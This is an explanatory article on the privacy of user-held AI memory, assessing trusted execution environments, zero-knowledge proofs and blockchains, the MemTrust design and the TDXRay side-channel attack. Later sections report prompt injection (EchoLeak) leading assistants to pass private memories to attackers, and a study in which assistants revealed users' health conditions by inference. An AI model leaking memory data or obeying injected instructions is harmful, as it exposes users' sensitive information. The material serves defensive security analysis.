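# Can trusted execution environments, zero-knowledge proofs and blockchains make user-held AI memory private in practice?

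## What user-held AI memory is and what the three tools promise

AI memory is the stored record of a person that an AI system draws on when it answers. It holds past conversations, facts, preferences and summaries, so the user doesn't have to explain the same things in every new chat. ChatGPT has had a memory since 2024, and Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot now have one too. The company behind each of these assistants keeps the record. With user-held memory, the user controls the storage, the keys or the access permissions instead, and can move the record to a different assistant.

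AI memory can be "user-held" even when it is stored on someone else's computers, as it is in many designs. Software there has to read the memory to use it. To keep it private, developers rely on three tools: trusted execution environments (protected areas inside a processor), zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else) and blockchains (shared records that no single party can alter).

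### What a memory contains

Suppose a user types to an assistant: "Neurologist says it's epilepsy. Starting lamotrigine on Monday. Haven't told work yet."

A memory system can keep this note in several forms, often at once. It can archive the raw message with a timestamp. A language model can summarize the conversation in a line such as "User has epilepsy and takes lamotrigine; employer does not know." The model can also extract single facts as subject, predicate and object (user, takes, lamotrigine), which form a graph linking the diagnosis to the user's doctor, job and driving licence. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), a comparison of memory architectures, finds all of these methods in existing systems.

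Most systems also compute an embedding of each item, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. A vector database stores these lists and quickly finds the nearest ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this makes it useful for fetching items related in meaning. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the note gets (0.8, 0.6, 0), the question "Could I take a job with lots of driving?" gets (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a saved pancake recipe gets (0, 0.28, 0.96). Each list has length 1, so the cosine, a common measure of closeness, is the sum of the products of matching numbers. It is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for the question and the note, and 0.8 × 0.28, or about 0.22, for the question and the recipe. The search therefore finds the note, even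 though it shares no words with the question.

Embeddings are a privacy risk, even though they look like noise to a human reader. Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemTrust*, a design for a memory store built inside protected hardware, that current systems keep embeddings in plain or reversible form, so anyone who obtains them may be able to reconstruct the text.

Users request few of the entries in their AI memory. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked to remember anything. The memories of 35% of the participants contained health information, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save it unless the user asked. The health figure is rough, because a language model labelled the entries and agreed with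 human annotators only about three-quarters of the time. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found nearly the same share of unrequested entries, 95%, among users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% of the 179,057 conversations they analysed contained personal health data. They also noticed that the memory could record a passing complaint as a lasting trait, so that someone who once asked about a cough was listed as having a persistent cough.

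Both studies looked at ChatGPT's older system of saved notes. In June 2026, OpenAI announced a more capable system in *Dreaming*, in which a background process synthesises a memory from many past chats. Users can review and correct a summary of that memory. This process makes the memory fresher and more useful, but what the system keeps is further removed from what the user typed.

### From the note to the prompt

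The hospital note goes through several steps before the AI uses it in a later answer, and different parties can read it at each step. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the Global Memory Workshop's report on a March 2026 meeting at Stanford, divides the path into observation, digestion and serving; storage falls in the middle.

**Capture.** The phone sends the note over an encrypted connection, and a server decrypts it. If the user typed the note into a commercial assistant, the AI company can now read it. In principle, the host can read it too. The host is whoever controls the physical server and the software that runs virtual machines on it, often a cloud company that rents machines to the AI company.

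**Digestion.** A language model has to read the note in plain text to turn it into a summary or a set of facts. The service that manages a user-held store often has no suitable model of its own. According to the Global Memory Workshop, most memory systems in use send the text to an outside model for summarising and filtering. An AI company may therefore see the diagnosis before the user's store has saved anything.

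**Storage.** A storage provider then holds the files or the database. Encryption stops the provider from reading them only if the provider doesn't hold the key. If only the user has the key, the provider sees scrambled data, its size and when someone reads or writes it. Data can also leak to other customers of the same service. Zhou and colleagues found that many memory systems separate customers by little more than a label in a shared database, so a fault could put a record of one person's epilepsy in another person's results.

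**Retrieval.** When the user asks about the driving job months later, the system computes an embedding of the question, compares it with the stored embeddings and retrieves the few closest matches. *TA-Mem* (2026) describes this as the usual method whatever the storage format. The machine that runs the comparison ordinarily works on unencrypted data, so whoever hosts it can read that data.

**The prompt.** The system sends the model some instructions, then the matching line about epilepsy and lamotrigine, then the question about the job. Whoever runs the model can read all of it, so the AI company learns the diagnosis even if the user owns the store, holds every key and has never used that company's memory feature. The hardest part of the problem is that an assistant can't use a memory until a model reads it.

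Other applications gain access at the same point. According to New America, a US think tank, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, lets memory and context move from one app to another. A calendar assistant with a broad enough permission could fetch the diagnosis along with the appointments. Other people can see the memory too. *What should AI forget?* (2026) considers friends who get into someone's account, and answers that bring up a sensitive fact where the user doesn't want it. A draft email to a manager that mentions the new medication would do a good deal of damage, even if no company or hacker had done anything wrong.

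### Why people want to hold it themselves

One reason for users to hold their own AI memory is to avoid lock-in, which grows as an assistant remembers more about them. In *AI & Data Portability*, the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which develops ways to move personal data between services, gives the example of someone who has spent years teaching an assistant their preferences and would lose all of that by switching.

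The other is that users can't easily see what a company keeps. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Li, 2025) reports interviews with 18 users, who often had an incomplete idea of how memory works and wanted to review, edit and delete what it held. Those controls exist, but they don't always do what they appear to do. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented people with unusual personal details, told five assistants about them (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika) and then asked what the assistants remembered. The memory visible to users contained about 20% less, on average, than the assistants could recall. Deleting everything greatly reduced what they recalled, but all five still produced some of the details afterwards. An outside audit can't determine where those details were kept.

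Several projects aim to reverse this arrangement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Personal Portable Memory* initiative aims for open public infrastructure through which people would own and control the memory that AI systems use. Its technical foundation is the Human Context Protocol, which *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a layer of personal preferences that the user controls, with access that is limited in scope and can be withdrawn. In the Global Memory Workshop's version, assistants never get the whole store. An authorisation service checks what each one may see, a "context router" picks the minimum for the task, and a log records every access. A pharmacy app, for example, could get the user's list of medicines but nothing about their employer.

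The tools people can use today are much cruder. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes the import tool that Google launched for Gemini in March 2026, in which the user pastes a block of text that another assistant has written about them. Anthropic has a similar tool, which its *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls experimental. The same document warns that Claude's memory concentrates on work and may drop personal details, so the record of epilepsy might be lost in the move. Direct transfers from one company to another are still rare, according to DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026).

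Moving a memory also doesn't guarantee its privacy. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* states that Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. Unless the user also deletes the original, two companies now hold the diagnosis instead of one.

### The local baseline

The simplest way to keep the note private is to store it on one's own device and run the model there too. The storage provider, the host and the AI company then have no access to it, which leaves only the software installed on the device and the people who can unlock it. Any scheme that puts memory on other people's computers should be compared with this. Zhou and colleagues set themselves that standard by aiming for confidentiality equivalent to local storage.

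User-held memory is less convenient. Memory stored on a laptop isn't available on the user's phone unless the user sets up a way to reach it, and losing the device means losing the memory unless there is a backup. The user also has to handle updates and repairs. The Global Memory Workshop notes that an earlier attempt, Solid pods (personal data stores with permissions that the owner can revoke), suffered from the trouble of self-hosting and a lack of compatible applications.

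The most powerful AI runs on server-class hardware, as Sun and Guzzo (2026) note in *Private AI*, a presentation of TikTok's work on protected cloud computing. A user who keeps everything local therefore has to accept a weaker assistant. One who keeps the memory at home but sends questions to a stronger model elsewhere loses the baseline's privacy, because the retrieved lines go out with the question. The workshop suggests a compromise in which small local models do the sensitive work and pass a task to a larger model only with explicit permission. This reduces what leaves the device, but it doesn't help with questions that the large model can't answer without knowing about the epilepsy.

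### What each tool promises

*Trusted execution environments.* Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a program has to decrypt data to work on them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to protect data during that work. It encrypts and isolates a running program so that the machine's operator should not be able to read or change it. The processor encrypts what the program writes to the memory chips, decrypts it only inside the processor and blocks other software, including the host's, from accessing it. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Some Nvidia graphics chips extend the protection to the hardware that runs large models.

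A distant user can't see any of this happen, so the promise needs a second part, remote attestation. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The same input always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. When a protected program starts, the hardware hashes the code, puts the hash in a report, and signs the report with an attestation key, a secret key that only genuine hardware should have. The user's phone checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the expected code, and sends the note about the epilepsy only if both checks pass.

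Attestation identifies the code, but someone still has to read the code to find out whether it is any good. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of this kind of hardware, also stress that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the rest, since the model may run inside a TEE while the memory service or the connected tools run outside it.

Information can also leak through a side channel, a by-product of computation such as timing or memory accesses, without anyone breaking the encryption. The sequence of memory locations a program touches, called its access pattern, can reveal something about the data. If questions about seizures always lead to the same few locations, an observer may infer the topic from the pattern even though the data is encrypted. Programs can avoid this through oblivious access, which means reading and writing in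 a pattern that doesn't depend on the data. A TEE's threat model specifies which attackers it should resist and which it leaves out, and so determines whether it has to withstand a given side channel.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover, who holds some data, convince a verifier that a statement about the data is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't at random, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who sees the colours is always right. One who is bluffing has a one-half chance each time, so would get twenty correct answers in a row about once in a million tries. The verifier becomes confident that the colours differ without learning which ball is red. Soundness is the property that a false statement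 has only a negligible probability of passing the check. Practical systems replace the rounds with algebra and produce a single file that anyone can check.

The user with epilepsy might use a zero-knowledge proof to claim a travel discount. The hospital signs a digital record of the diagnosis. The user's phone then computes a proof that it holds a record with a valid hospital signature and that the condition in it qualifies for the discount. The transport company checks the proof without learning which condition it is. The phone, as prover, still has to handle the unencrypted record, and the proof is only as accurate as what the hospital signed. The proof would not help an assistant answer the question about the driving job, because the model needs the diagnosis itself to do that.

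Such proofs often refer to a commitment, a short value that binds someone to a piece of data without revealing it. One way to make a commitment is to hash the data together with a long random number, *c* = *H*(*data*, *r*), and keep *r* secret. Without *r*, someone could easily recognise the hash of "epilepsy" by hashing a list of diseases, because there are only so many diagnoses. A keyed hash addresses the same weakness by requiring a secret key to compute or check the hash.

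A *blockchain* is a list of records that many computers keep in matching copies and extend by an agreed rule. The records are grouped into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before. Altering an old record changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next block, and the altered copy differs from the others. Anybody can read everything on a public blockchain, so the note itself should not be stored there. Designs for AI memory normally keep the contents off-chain, in ordinary storage, and write only a reference or a commitment on-chain, perhaps with a list of who may read what.

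### Four meanings of "private"

A developer who calls a product's memory private may be promising any of four things. Confidentiality means that nobody reads the note about the epilepsy without permission. Integrity means that nobody secretly replaces the note with an outdated version or changes what it says, such as the dose of lamotrigine. Control over sharing means that the user can show the pharmacy the list of medicines without showing the employer anything. Deletion means that the note is erased when the user wants it to be.

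| Tool | Confidentiality | Integrity | Control over sharing | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE with attestation | Yes, against the host, while data are in use | Yes, for the running program | Indirectly: it can run the permission rules and show which code does so | Only by destroying a key it holds |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, against the verifier | Yes, for the statement it proves | Yes: the user hands over one fact instead of the record | No |
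| Blockchain | No | Yes, for what is on-chain | Partly: it records who has permission | No, and it gets in the way |

Integrity is the only column with a yes for every tool, but it is probably not what most people mean by privacy. It also doesn't guarantee that a record is accurate. If the summary contained the wrong diagnosis, a blockchain will preserve the commitment to that wrong diagnosis.

None of the tools lets a user take back data once an app has fetched it. If a user withdraws the pharmacy app's permission, a well-built store will refuse the next request, but the list of medicines the app fetched last week is already on the app's servers.

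Deletion fares worst, because blockchains are designed so that nobody can quietly remove an entry. The European guidelines on blockchains and the right to erasure address this difficulty. The usual workaround is key destruction, in which the system deletes the decryption key and leaves the encrypted data in place but unreadable. This works as long as no other copy of the key and no unencrypted copy of the data survives. By the time of deletion, the three short sentences about the epilepsy may exist as a raw message, a summary, an embedding and a few links in a graph, and the system has to find every one of them.

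## MemTrust, a memory store built inside protected hardware

MemTrust, which Zhou and colleagues published in January 2026, is the most complete public design for keeping AI memory inside TEEs. Two of its four authors work at Supermem AI, a memory company. The design is meant to let a cloud company run the memory store without being able to read it. Users could then reach their memory from any device or assistant, as with an ordinary online service, while keeping it as confidential as data stored on a laptop.

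The MemTrust prototype has about 20,000 lines of code and runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. A small program called the Sentinel has the highest privileges in that machine and handles keys, attestation and incoming connections. The databases and the AI software run with fewer privileges, so a bug in them shouldn't expose the master keys.

### The five layers

The storage layer encrypts all data before it leaves the TEE for the host's disks. It cuts files into fixed-size blocks and encrypts each one separately. The index of embeddings can be too big for protected memory, so the most-used parts stay there and the rest stays encrypted on disk until a search needs it. In the graph of facts, the number of links an entry has could also reveal information. MemTrust therefore pads the records to a fixed size, adds fake links and splits heavily connected entries into several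 blocks, so that an entry with two links looks the same on disk as one with a hundred.

A host that can't read the data could still replace it with an old copy, perhaps one from before the user corrected the dose of lamotrigine. Forough and colleagues warn that TEEs don't prevent this by default. MemTrust uses a Merkle tree, in which the system hashes every block, then repeatedly hashes those hashes together until one root hash remains. The TEE keeps the root or relies on a counter that can't run backwards. An outdated block produces a different root, so the TEE detects the swap when it next reads the block.

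Zhou and colleagues let either the user hold the master key or the TEE derive it. If the TEE derives it, the user holds no key, and the memory is user-held only in the sense that the attested code obeys the user's permissions. The prototype ties the encrypted files to one particular processor, so the user can't simply copy them to another provider. To move the data, Zhou and colleagues propose a protocol in which two TEEs check each other's attestation and then transfer it over an encrypted channel.

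The note about the epilepsy first arrives at the extraction stage. The phone's encrypted connection ends inside the TEE, and the attestation report is part of the handshake, so the phone can check the TEE's code before it sends the note. The note is then in plain text in the TEE's memory while models extract facts from it and compute its embedding. To hide when the user is active, MemTrust saves updates in batches at a fixed rate and writes dummy data when there is nothing to save.

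In the learning layer, background programs decrypt recent memories inside the TEE, use a language model to help merge them and store the encrypted result. They also let unused memories fade according to *R* = *e*^(−*t*/*S*), where *R* is retention, *t* is the time elapsed and *S* is the memory's strength, which rises whenever a retrieval proves useful. With a strength of 30 days, retention falls to 37% after 30 days and 5% after 90. The paper is unclear about whether faded memories are deleted. In one passage, the system moves them to a compressed archive "for forensic recall"; in another, it re-encrypts them with a garbage key and marks the space as free.

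The retrieval layer searches by keyword, full text, embedding and graph at the same time, and ranks the results inside the TEE. The matching text is unencrypted there and in any application that receives it.

MemTrust's governance component controls which data each application may receive. The access rules are part of the code that the hardware measures, so if a cloud administrator loosened them, the hash would change and clients would refuse to connect. Taken literally, this also means that the hash changes whenever the user edits a permission, which would be awkward in daily use. Each approved application gets a token that works only on its own connection, so a thief can't use it elsewhere. MemTrust logs every request in a chain of hashes and periodically posts the latest hash to a public blockchain or a similar log. If an administrator deletes recent entries to hide an access, the log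 no longer matches the posted hash.

### Deleting a memory by destroying its key

MemTrust gives each memory unit, which can be a document, a conversation or a single fact, its own encryption key and keeps these keys in a vault inside the TEE. When the user asks for a deletion, the system destroys the key, which is almost instant however large the record is. Overwriting every copy of the record in a cloud would be slow, and the user couldn't check that it happened. This design requires a great many keys, and in a system with billions of embeddings the vault itself becomes a large database.

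The summary, graph entries and embedding made from a message can each have their own key, so destroying the message's key leaves them readable. The system therefore has to record what each item was made from, and it has to rewrite a summary that merges ten conversations when the user deletes one of them.

Zhou and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which the TEE derives keys from a master key. If a fixed calculation produced a unit's key, the TEE could repeat it after the deletion, so the key must also depend on a random value that is destroyed with it. The vault must survive a restart, so an encrypted copy of it sits on a disk the host controls. If the host keeps last month's copy and the TEE accepts it, the destroyed key comes back. So deletion also depends on the protection against old data. Even when all of this works, whether destroying a key counts as erasure remains a legal question.

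### Why decoy reads are weaker than oblivious access

Encryption doesn't hide which parts of the disk or memory a search accesses. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a private search system from UC Berkeley, UT Austin and Nvidia, reviews more than a decade of research on what an observer can learn from these access patterns. In one attack on encrypted keyword search, an observer who already knew roughly ten queries recovered about 85% of the queries. Most of this research concerns keywords, but a more recent study found that access patterns can also reveal which embeddings a search fetched.

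MemTrust adds decoys to its searches. It sometimes detours through irrelevant entries, and for each group of embeddings it needs, it also fetches *k* − 1 dummy groups and discards them inside the TEE. Zhou and colleagues call this "best-effort protection" and claim it only against a curious cloud provider or someone who sees a snapshot of the system.

Full oblivious access is a much stronger property. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *O2N2*, another private search system, use the standard definition. A program is oblivious if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

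Δ(Access(*x*), Access(*x*′)) ≤ negl(*λ*).

Access(*x*) is the distribution of access patterns that the input *x* produces. Δ measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The right-hand side becomes negligibly small as the security parameter *λ* grows, so someone who watches every access learns practically nothing about which input produced the pattern.

Suppose a store has 100 groups of embeddings, and each search reads the right group plus one random decoy. A search about seizures always reads the epilepsy group, while a search about pancakes reads it only when it is the decoy, one time in 99. The two searches look the same only if each one's decoy is the other's group, so Δ is 98/99, or about 0.99. An observer who doesn't know what the groups contain can still see that one group is read repeatedly, and infer that the user keeps returning to one subject.

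Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides access patterns by moving each item to a new random place after every access, so that a repeated read looks like a fresh one. Zhou and colleagues decided against it because of its "exponential overhead". That overstates the problem, since the overhead per access in the usual schemes grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, or the square of that logarithm. Onyx uses ORAM to hide disk accesses, though not accesses to the TEE's own memory. With an index of 20 million embeddings, it answers a query in about 12 milliseconds and handles about 70 queries a second on one virtual processor.

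O2N2 hides both. Searching a million short embeddings takes 1.28 milliseconds, 16 times as long as with a common unprotected method but still too short a delay for a person to notice. Longer embeddings are harder to search. With 8.8 million embeddings of 768 numbers each, a search takes 53 milliseconds and the index fills 2.5 terabytes, even though Li and colleagues lowered their accuracy target for that test from 90% to 80%.

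One person's memory is usually far smaller. The ChatGPT users studied by Dash and colleagues had about 26 saved entries each. Even 10,000 embeddings of 1,000 numbers take up about 40 megabytes, so a server could compare each question with all of them, in the same order every time, within milliseconds. This is the simplest form of oblivious access, provided that the system also picks and fetches the matching text in a fixed pattern. MemTrust's decoys make more sense for large company archives, which it is also meant to serve.

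### What the protection costs

Zhou and colleagues put the overhead of MemTrust at under 20%. The figure is for AMD hardware and what they call an enterprise workload of 10,000 documents, 50,000 emails and a million graph facts, which they compare with the same system outside a TEE. They give no table of results for that workload, so a reader can't check how the total comes about. What they do give is a set of figures for separate parts of the system:

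| Part of MemTrust | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Memory encryption by the processor | 2–3% more delay |
| Random disk access with integrity checks | 15–20% less throughput |
| Sequential disk access | Under 8% |
| Embedding search in encrypted memory | 15–20% more delay |
| Graph database | Under 5% |
| Extraction models on the processor | 20–30% more delay |
| Extraction models on an Nvidia H100 | 5–15% |
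| Re-encryption that hides what the system forgets | About 12% of processor time, in the background |
| First connection, with attestation | 50–100 milliseconds in one passage, 150–250 in another |
| Search with decoys | 2–3 times the memory bandwidth |

Most of these are compatible with a total overhead of under 20%, but the last one isn't. According to Zhou and colleagues, the number of searches per second falls in proportion to the extra bandwidth, so a server handles only a half or a third as many. The 20% figure can hold only if search is a small part of the workload or the decoys are mostly off. It is better read as the overhead of encryption alone, excluding the overhead of hiding access patterns. Searches are short, so a single user would hardly notice the difference, but the operator would pay more for servers. Administrators can turn the decoys down.

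The language model needs a graphics chip, and estimates of how much a TEE reduces its performance vary widely. Forough and colleagues cite a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses. The researchers, who work at Mozilla-owned Anonym, ran two open models on a rented H100 with and without protection. At a steady rate of requests, the first word of an answer took 22% longer to arrive with the smaller model and 28% longer with the larger one. Total output fell by 15% and 17%. (Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower, protected figure.) They advise operators to reserve 15–25% extra capacity.

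*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, tested eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The main processor sends work to the graphics chip in many small instructions, and in protected mode each one takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. In a stripped-down test, this made each step of text generation take 2.4 times as long. When the software sent all of a step's instructions together, the penalty dropped to 4%. With full models, they measured a loss of 1–3% with well-tuned software and 30–40% with standard software. They didn't test whether the protection works.

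*EnclaveX* (2026) tested Nvidia's H200 and found that TEE overhead was high for short inputs processed a few at a time, but shrank as inputs and batches grew. A busy service that processes many users' questions together should therefore have less overhead than a small one. The overhead of TEEs on graphics chips no longer looks like a serious obstacle to private memory.

### When the model is outside the TEE

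MemTrust's privacy protection is weakest when it uses a commercial model that runs elsewhere. When the prototype runs Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on a protected graphics chip, a user's note never leaves protected hardware. For harder tasks it calls an outside model, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and whoever runs that model can read the prompt.

MemTrust uses a proxy inside the TEE to try to limit the damage. The proxy uses fixed rules and a small language model to look for names, phone numbers, card numbers, project names and similar details, and replaces each one it finds with a placeholder such as "[PERSON_1]". An encrypted table records what each placeholder stands for, and the proxy puts the real words back when the answer arrives.

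Masking would do very little for the note about the epilepsy, which contains no names or numbers. The sensitive part is the meaning, which the model needs to help. If the proxy also masked "epilepsy" and "lamotrigine", the model couldn't say whether a job with lots of driving was a good idea. Zhou and colleagues concede that someone could still infer context from a masked prompt. They consider outside models most appropriate for non-sensitive uses, or for cases where the user has explicitly agreed and there are suitable safeguards, which rules out most of the memories that people especially want to protect.

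Masking a prompt may not hide whose diagnosis it contains. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to test a scenario in which an AI company has a user's older chats under a known identity and then receives new ones through an anonymous proxy. By comparing embeddings, they linked at least one new conversation to the right person for 50–75% of users in a set of programming chats, and for up to 10% in a set of general chats. They chose a threshold at which the method wrongly matched 10% of the people who weren't in the company's records. Rewriting the prompts had a negligible effect, even with a tool that inserts the same kind of placeholders as MemTrust.

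The programming result comes from only about 30 people, whose chats were probably easy to link because people work on the same project for weeks. The general figure is a better guide for most users and is much less alarming. But a memory system may raise that figure, since it adds the same few personal facts to many prompts. Pham and colleagues didn't test this.

### What an authorised agent can give away

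A TEE protects memory from people who shouldn't have access to it, but it doesn't stop an assistant that has permission to read a memory from passing it on. Forough and colleagues describe how prompt injection can cause this. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email that the assistant reads. The assistant can't reliably distinguish these from its user's instructions, and may put private data into a message or a request to another service. The hardware doesn't block this, because the correct code is running and the request for the data came from an authorized application. The survey's example is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that allowed a single malicious email to trigger a leak without the user doing anything.

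MemTrust's access rules limit what an assistant can be tricked into revealing. A calendar assistant that can read only appointments can't disclose the user's diagnosis, though an appointment with a neurologist could hint at it. But broad permissions are more convenient, and the assistants that help most with everyday life need them.

An assistant can also reveal private information without being attacked. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models the memories of invented people and had them answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. A separate model then read only the message and the reply and tried to guess the person's health condition, religion or financial trouble. In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for a guest with diabetes never mentions the condition, but asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast.

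When instructed to protect privacy, three of the models explicitly included the sensitive fact in their replies in less than 1% of cases. But in 16–25% of cases, the guesser's top three answers included the fact for at least one of five replies. Those figures exclude lucky guesses, which Huang and colleagues estimated by repeating the test without the sensitive memories. A recipient who sees one reply and isn't looking for secrets would learn less. The replies didn't need the sensitive details, because the researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without them.

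### What "local-equivalent" security would take

Zhou and colleagues promise security equivalent to keeping the memory on the user's own hardware, where no AI company reads the prompt and nobody watches how the memory is accessed. To match that, the language model would have to run inside the TEE, and the access patterns would have to be fully or almost fully oblivious. Zhou and colleagues admit that a patient observer could still learn something from the size and timing of network traffic, and that the timing of disk access may show how much of the memory is in active use.

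The user also has to trust the code, which includes MemTrust itself as well as the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and the software that connects them. If an attacker broke into the Python part, the Sentinel would still protect the master keys, but the attacker could read whatever memories that part was processing at the time.

MemTrust promises a formal threat model in its introduction but doesn't provide one. According to its security analysis, users no longer have to trust the cloud company's engineers, the software that runs the virtual machines, the host's operating system or the disks, but they still have to trust the chip. The analysis therefore excludes attackers who can defeat the chip, including a host who attaches a device to the memory bus, as researchers did in TEE.fail. MemTrust only partly defends against side channels, and researchers have recovered prompts from another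 type of protected virtual machine by tracking its memory accesses. Onyx and O2N2 also exclude attacks that break the hardware.

A TEE also does not make the host keep the service running. Forough and colleagues note that a cloud operator can slow a protected machine down, refuse to start it or shut it off. The cloud company that MemTrust is meant to keep out already has the chip and the power switch. With a laptop, the user has both, and an attacker has to get hold of the machine first.

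## TDXRay: reading prompts from a protected virtual machine's memory accesses

A host can recover most of what a user types to a language model inside a confidential virtual machine, even though the machine's memory stays encrypted. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, demonstrated this on Intel TDX in *TDXRay*. They used a side channel, observing from the host which parts of memory the protected machine accessed and working out the words from that.

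### How a table lookup gives away a word

A language model works on numbers, so software called a tokenizer splits the user's text into short pieces, called tokens, and looks up each token's number in a table, the model's vocabulary. Each entry has its own place in memory, so the places the tokenizer reads depend on the text.

Suppose a vocabulary has only six entries, each in its own block of memory:

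| Piece of text | Token number | Memory block |
|---|---|---|
| boss | 12 | 5 |
| epilepsy | 47 | 2 |
| my | 8 | 6 |
| pancakes | 31 | 1 |
| suspects | 90 | 4 |
| wants | 55 | 3 |

For "My boss suspects epilepsy", the tokenizer accesses blocks 6, 5, 4 and 2. For "My boss wants pancakes", it accesses 6, 5, 3 and 1. The host can't read the encrypted blocks, but anyone can download a public model's vocabulary, and a host that knows which block holds each entry can turn 6, 5, 4, 2 back into the first sentence.

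Real vocabularies are much larger. Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, has 128,256 entries, and Google's Gemma 3 has 262,144. A rare word such as "lamotrigine" usually takes several tokens, and a few entries can share a block. The tokenizer also looks up fragments that it doesn't use. For a test prompt that began with "Please", for instance, it also looked up "le", "ea" and "lease". The host therefore gets a jumble of text that contains the prompt. In their main test, Hornetz and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to extract the prompt.

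### What the host recovered

The attacker in these tests is the host, or someone who has broken into the host's systems. Unlike the attackers in TEE.fail, this attacker uses only software and doesn't need physical access to the server. The host still manages the protected machine's memory, and its programs share the processor's caches (small, fast stores for recently used data) with that machine. The attacker can use both to learn which 64-byte blocks of memory the machine has just used. Hornetz and colleagues found such signals on three generations of Intel server processors, Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, and ran the prompt tests on Granite Rapids, the newest of the three.

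The host needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights, the numbers learned in training. A company that secretly adapts a public model is still exposed if it keeps the standard vocabulary, as most do. The host must first find the table in memory by sending the service thousands of prompts. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2 and has to be repeated whenever the service restarts. The host of a public service can send these prompts by signing up as a customer. A virtual machine that only answers its owner would be harder to attack this way.

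For the main test, Hornetz and colleagues took 500 one-sentence questions from a standard dataset and let the model process each one once. They scored each recovered prompt *P*′ against the original *P* with

similarity = 1 − *d*(*P*, *P*′) / max(|*P*|, |*P*′|).

Here *d* is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and |*P*| is the length of *P* in characters. If the host recovered "lamotrigene" instead of "lamotrigine", the similarity would be 1 − 1/11, or about 91%, which is close to the average in the test.

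The researchers also made up 500 customer profiles, with addresses, US Social Security numbers and credit card details, and counted an item as recovered only if every character was right.

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity under 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
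| Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence, correctly cites the result as over 90% similarity, but the host recovered about six in ten prompts exactly. The difference hardly matters for privacy, because a sentence with a few wrong letters usually still reveals a diagnosis. Home addresses had a lower success rate than shorter items, partly because of trivial errors such as "Ave/" for "Ave."

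While the host was observing, the tokenizer took an average of 62 milliseconds per question for Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds for Gemma 3, so a user would be unlikely to notice.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The virtual machine had one virtual processor, the chip ran at a fixed speed, and a test program fed prompts to llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models. Both models had only about a billion parameters, but their size shouldn't matter much because the attack targets the tokenizer, not the model. Hornetz and colleagues didn't test a busy service that tokenizes many people's prompts at once, which would probably be harder to follow.

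### Why memories leak along with the question

Protecting the graphics chip doesn't prevent this attack. Tokenization normally happens on the main processor, so the host has already seen the lookups by the time the graphics chip receives the token numbers. Moving the tokenizer onto the graphics chip would hide the lookups, but Lee and colleagues found that this made tokenization 632 times slower. Graphics chips are fast when they do the same thing to many numbers at once, but each step of tokenization depends on the result of the previous one.

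The tokenizer processes the whole prompt as one text, including the memories the assistant has added to the user's question. If the user asks "Could I take a job with lots of driving?", the host can recover both the question and an added memory that the user never typed in this conversation, such as "User has epilepsy and takes lamotrigine; employer does not know."

A leaky tokenizer undoes much of the protection that a private memory store provides. MemTrust's decoy reads, for example, make it harder for the host to tell which memory a search fetched, but the tokenizer would then reveal that memory's text. This would happen even if the store's accesses were fully oblivious.

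The host also gets more chances to read a memory than an ordinary prompt. The tokenizer processes the epilepsy note when a model first extracts facts from it, when a background program merges it with other memories, and each time it is retrieved for a question. If the host misses a word the first time, it may recover that word later.

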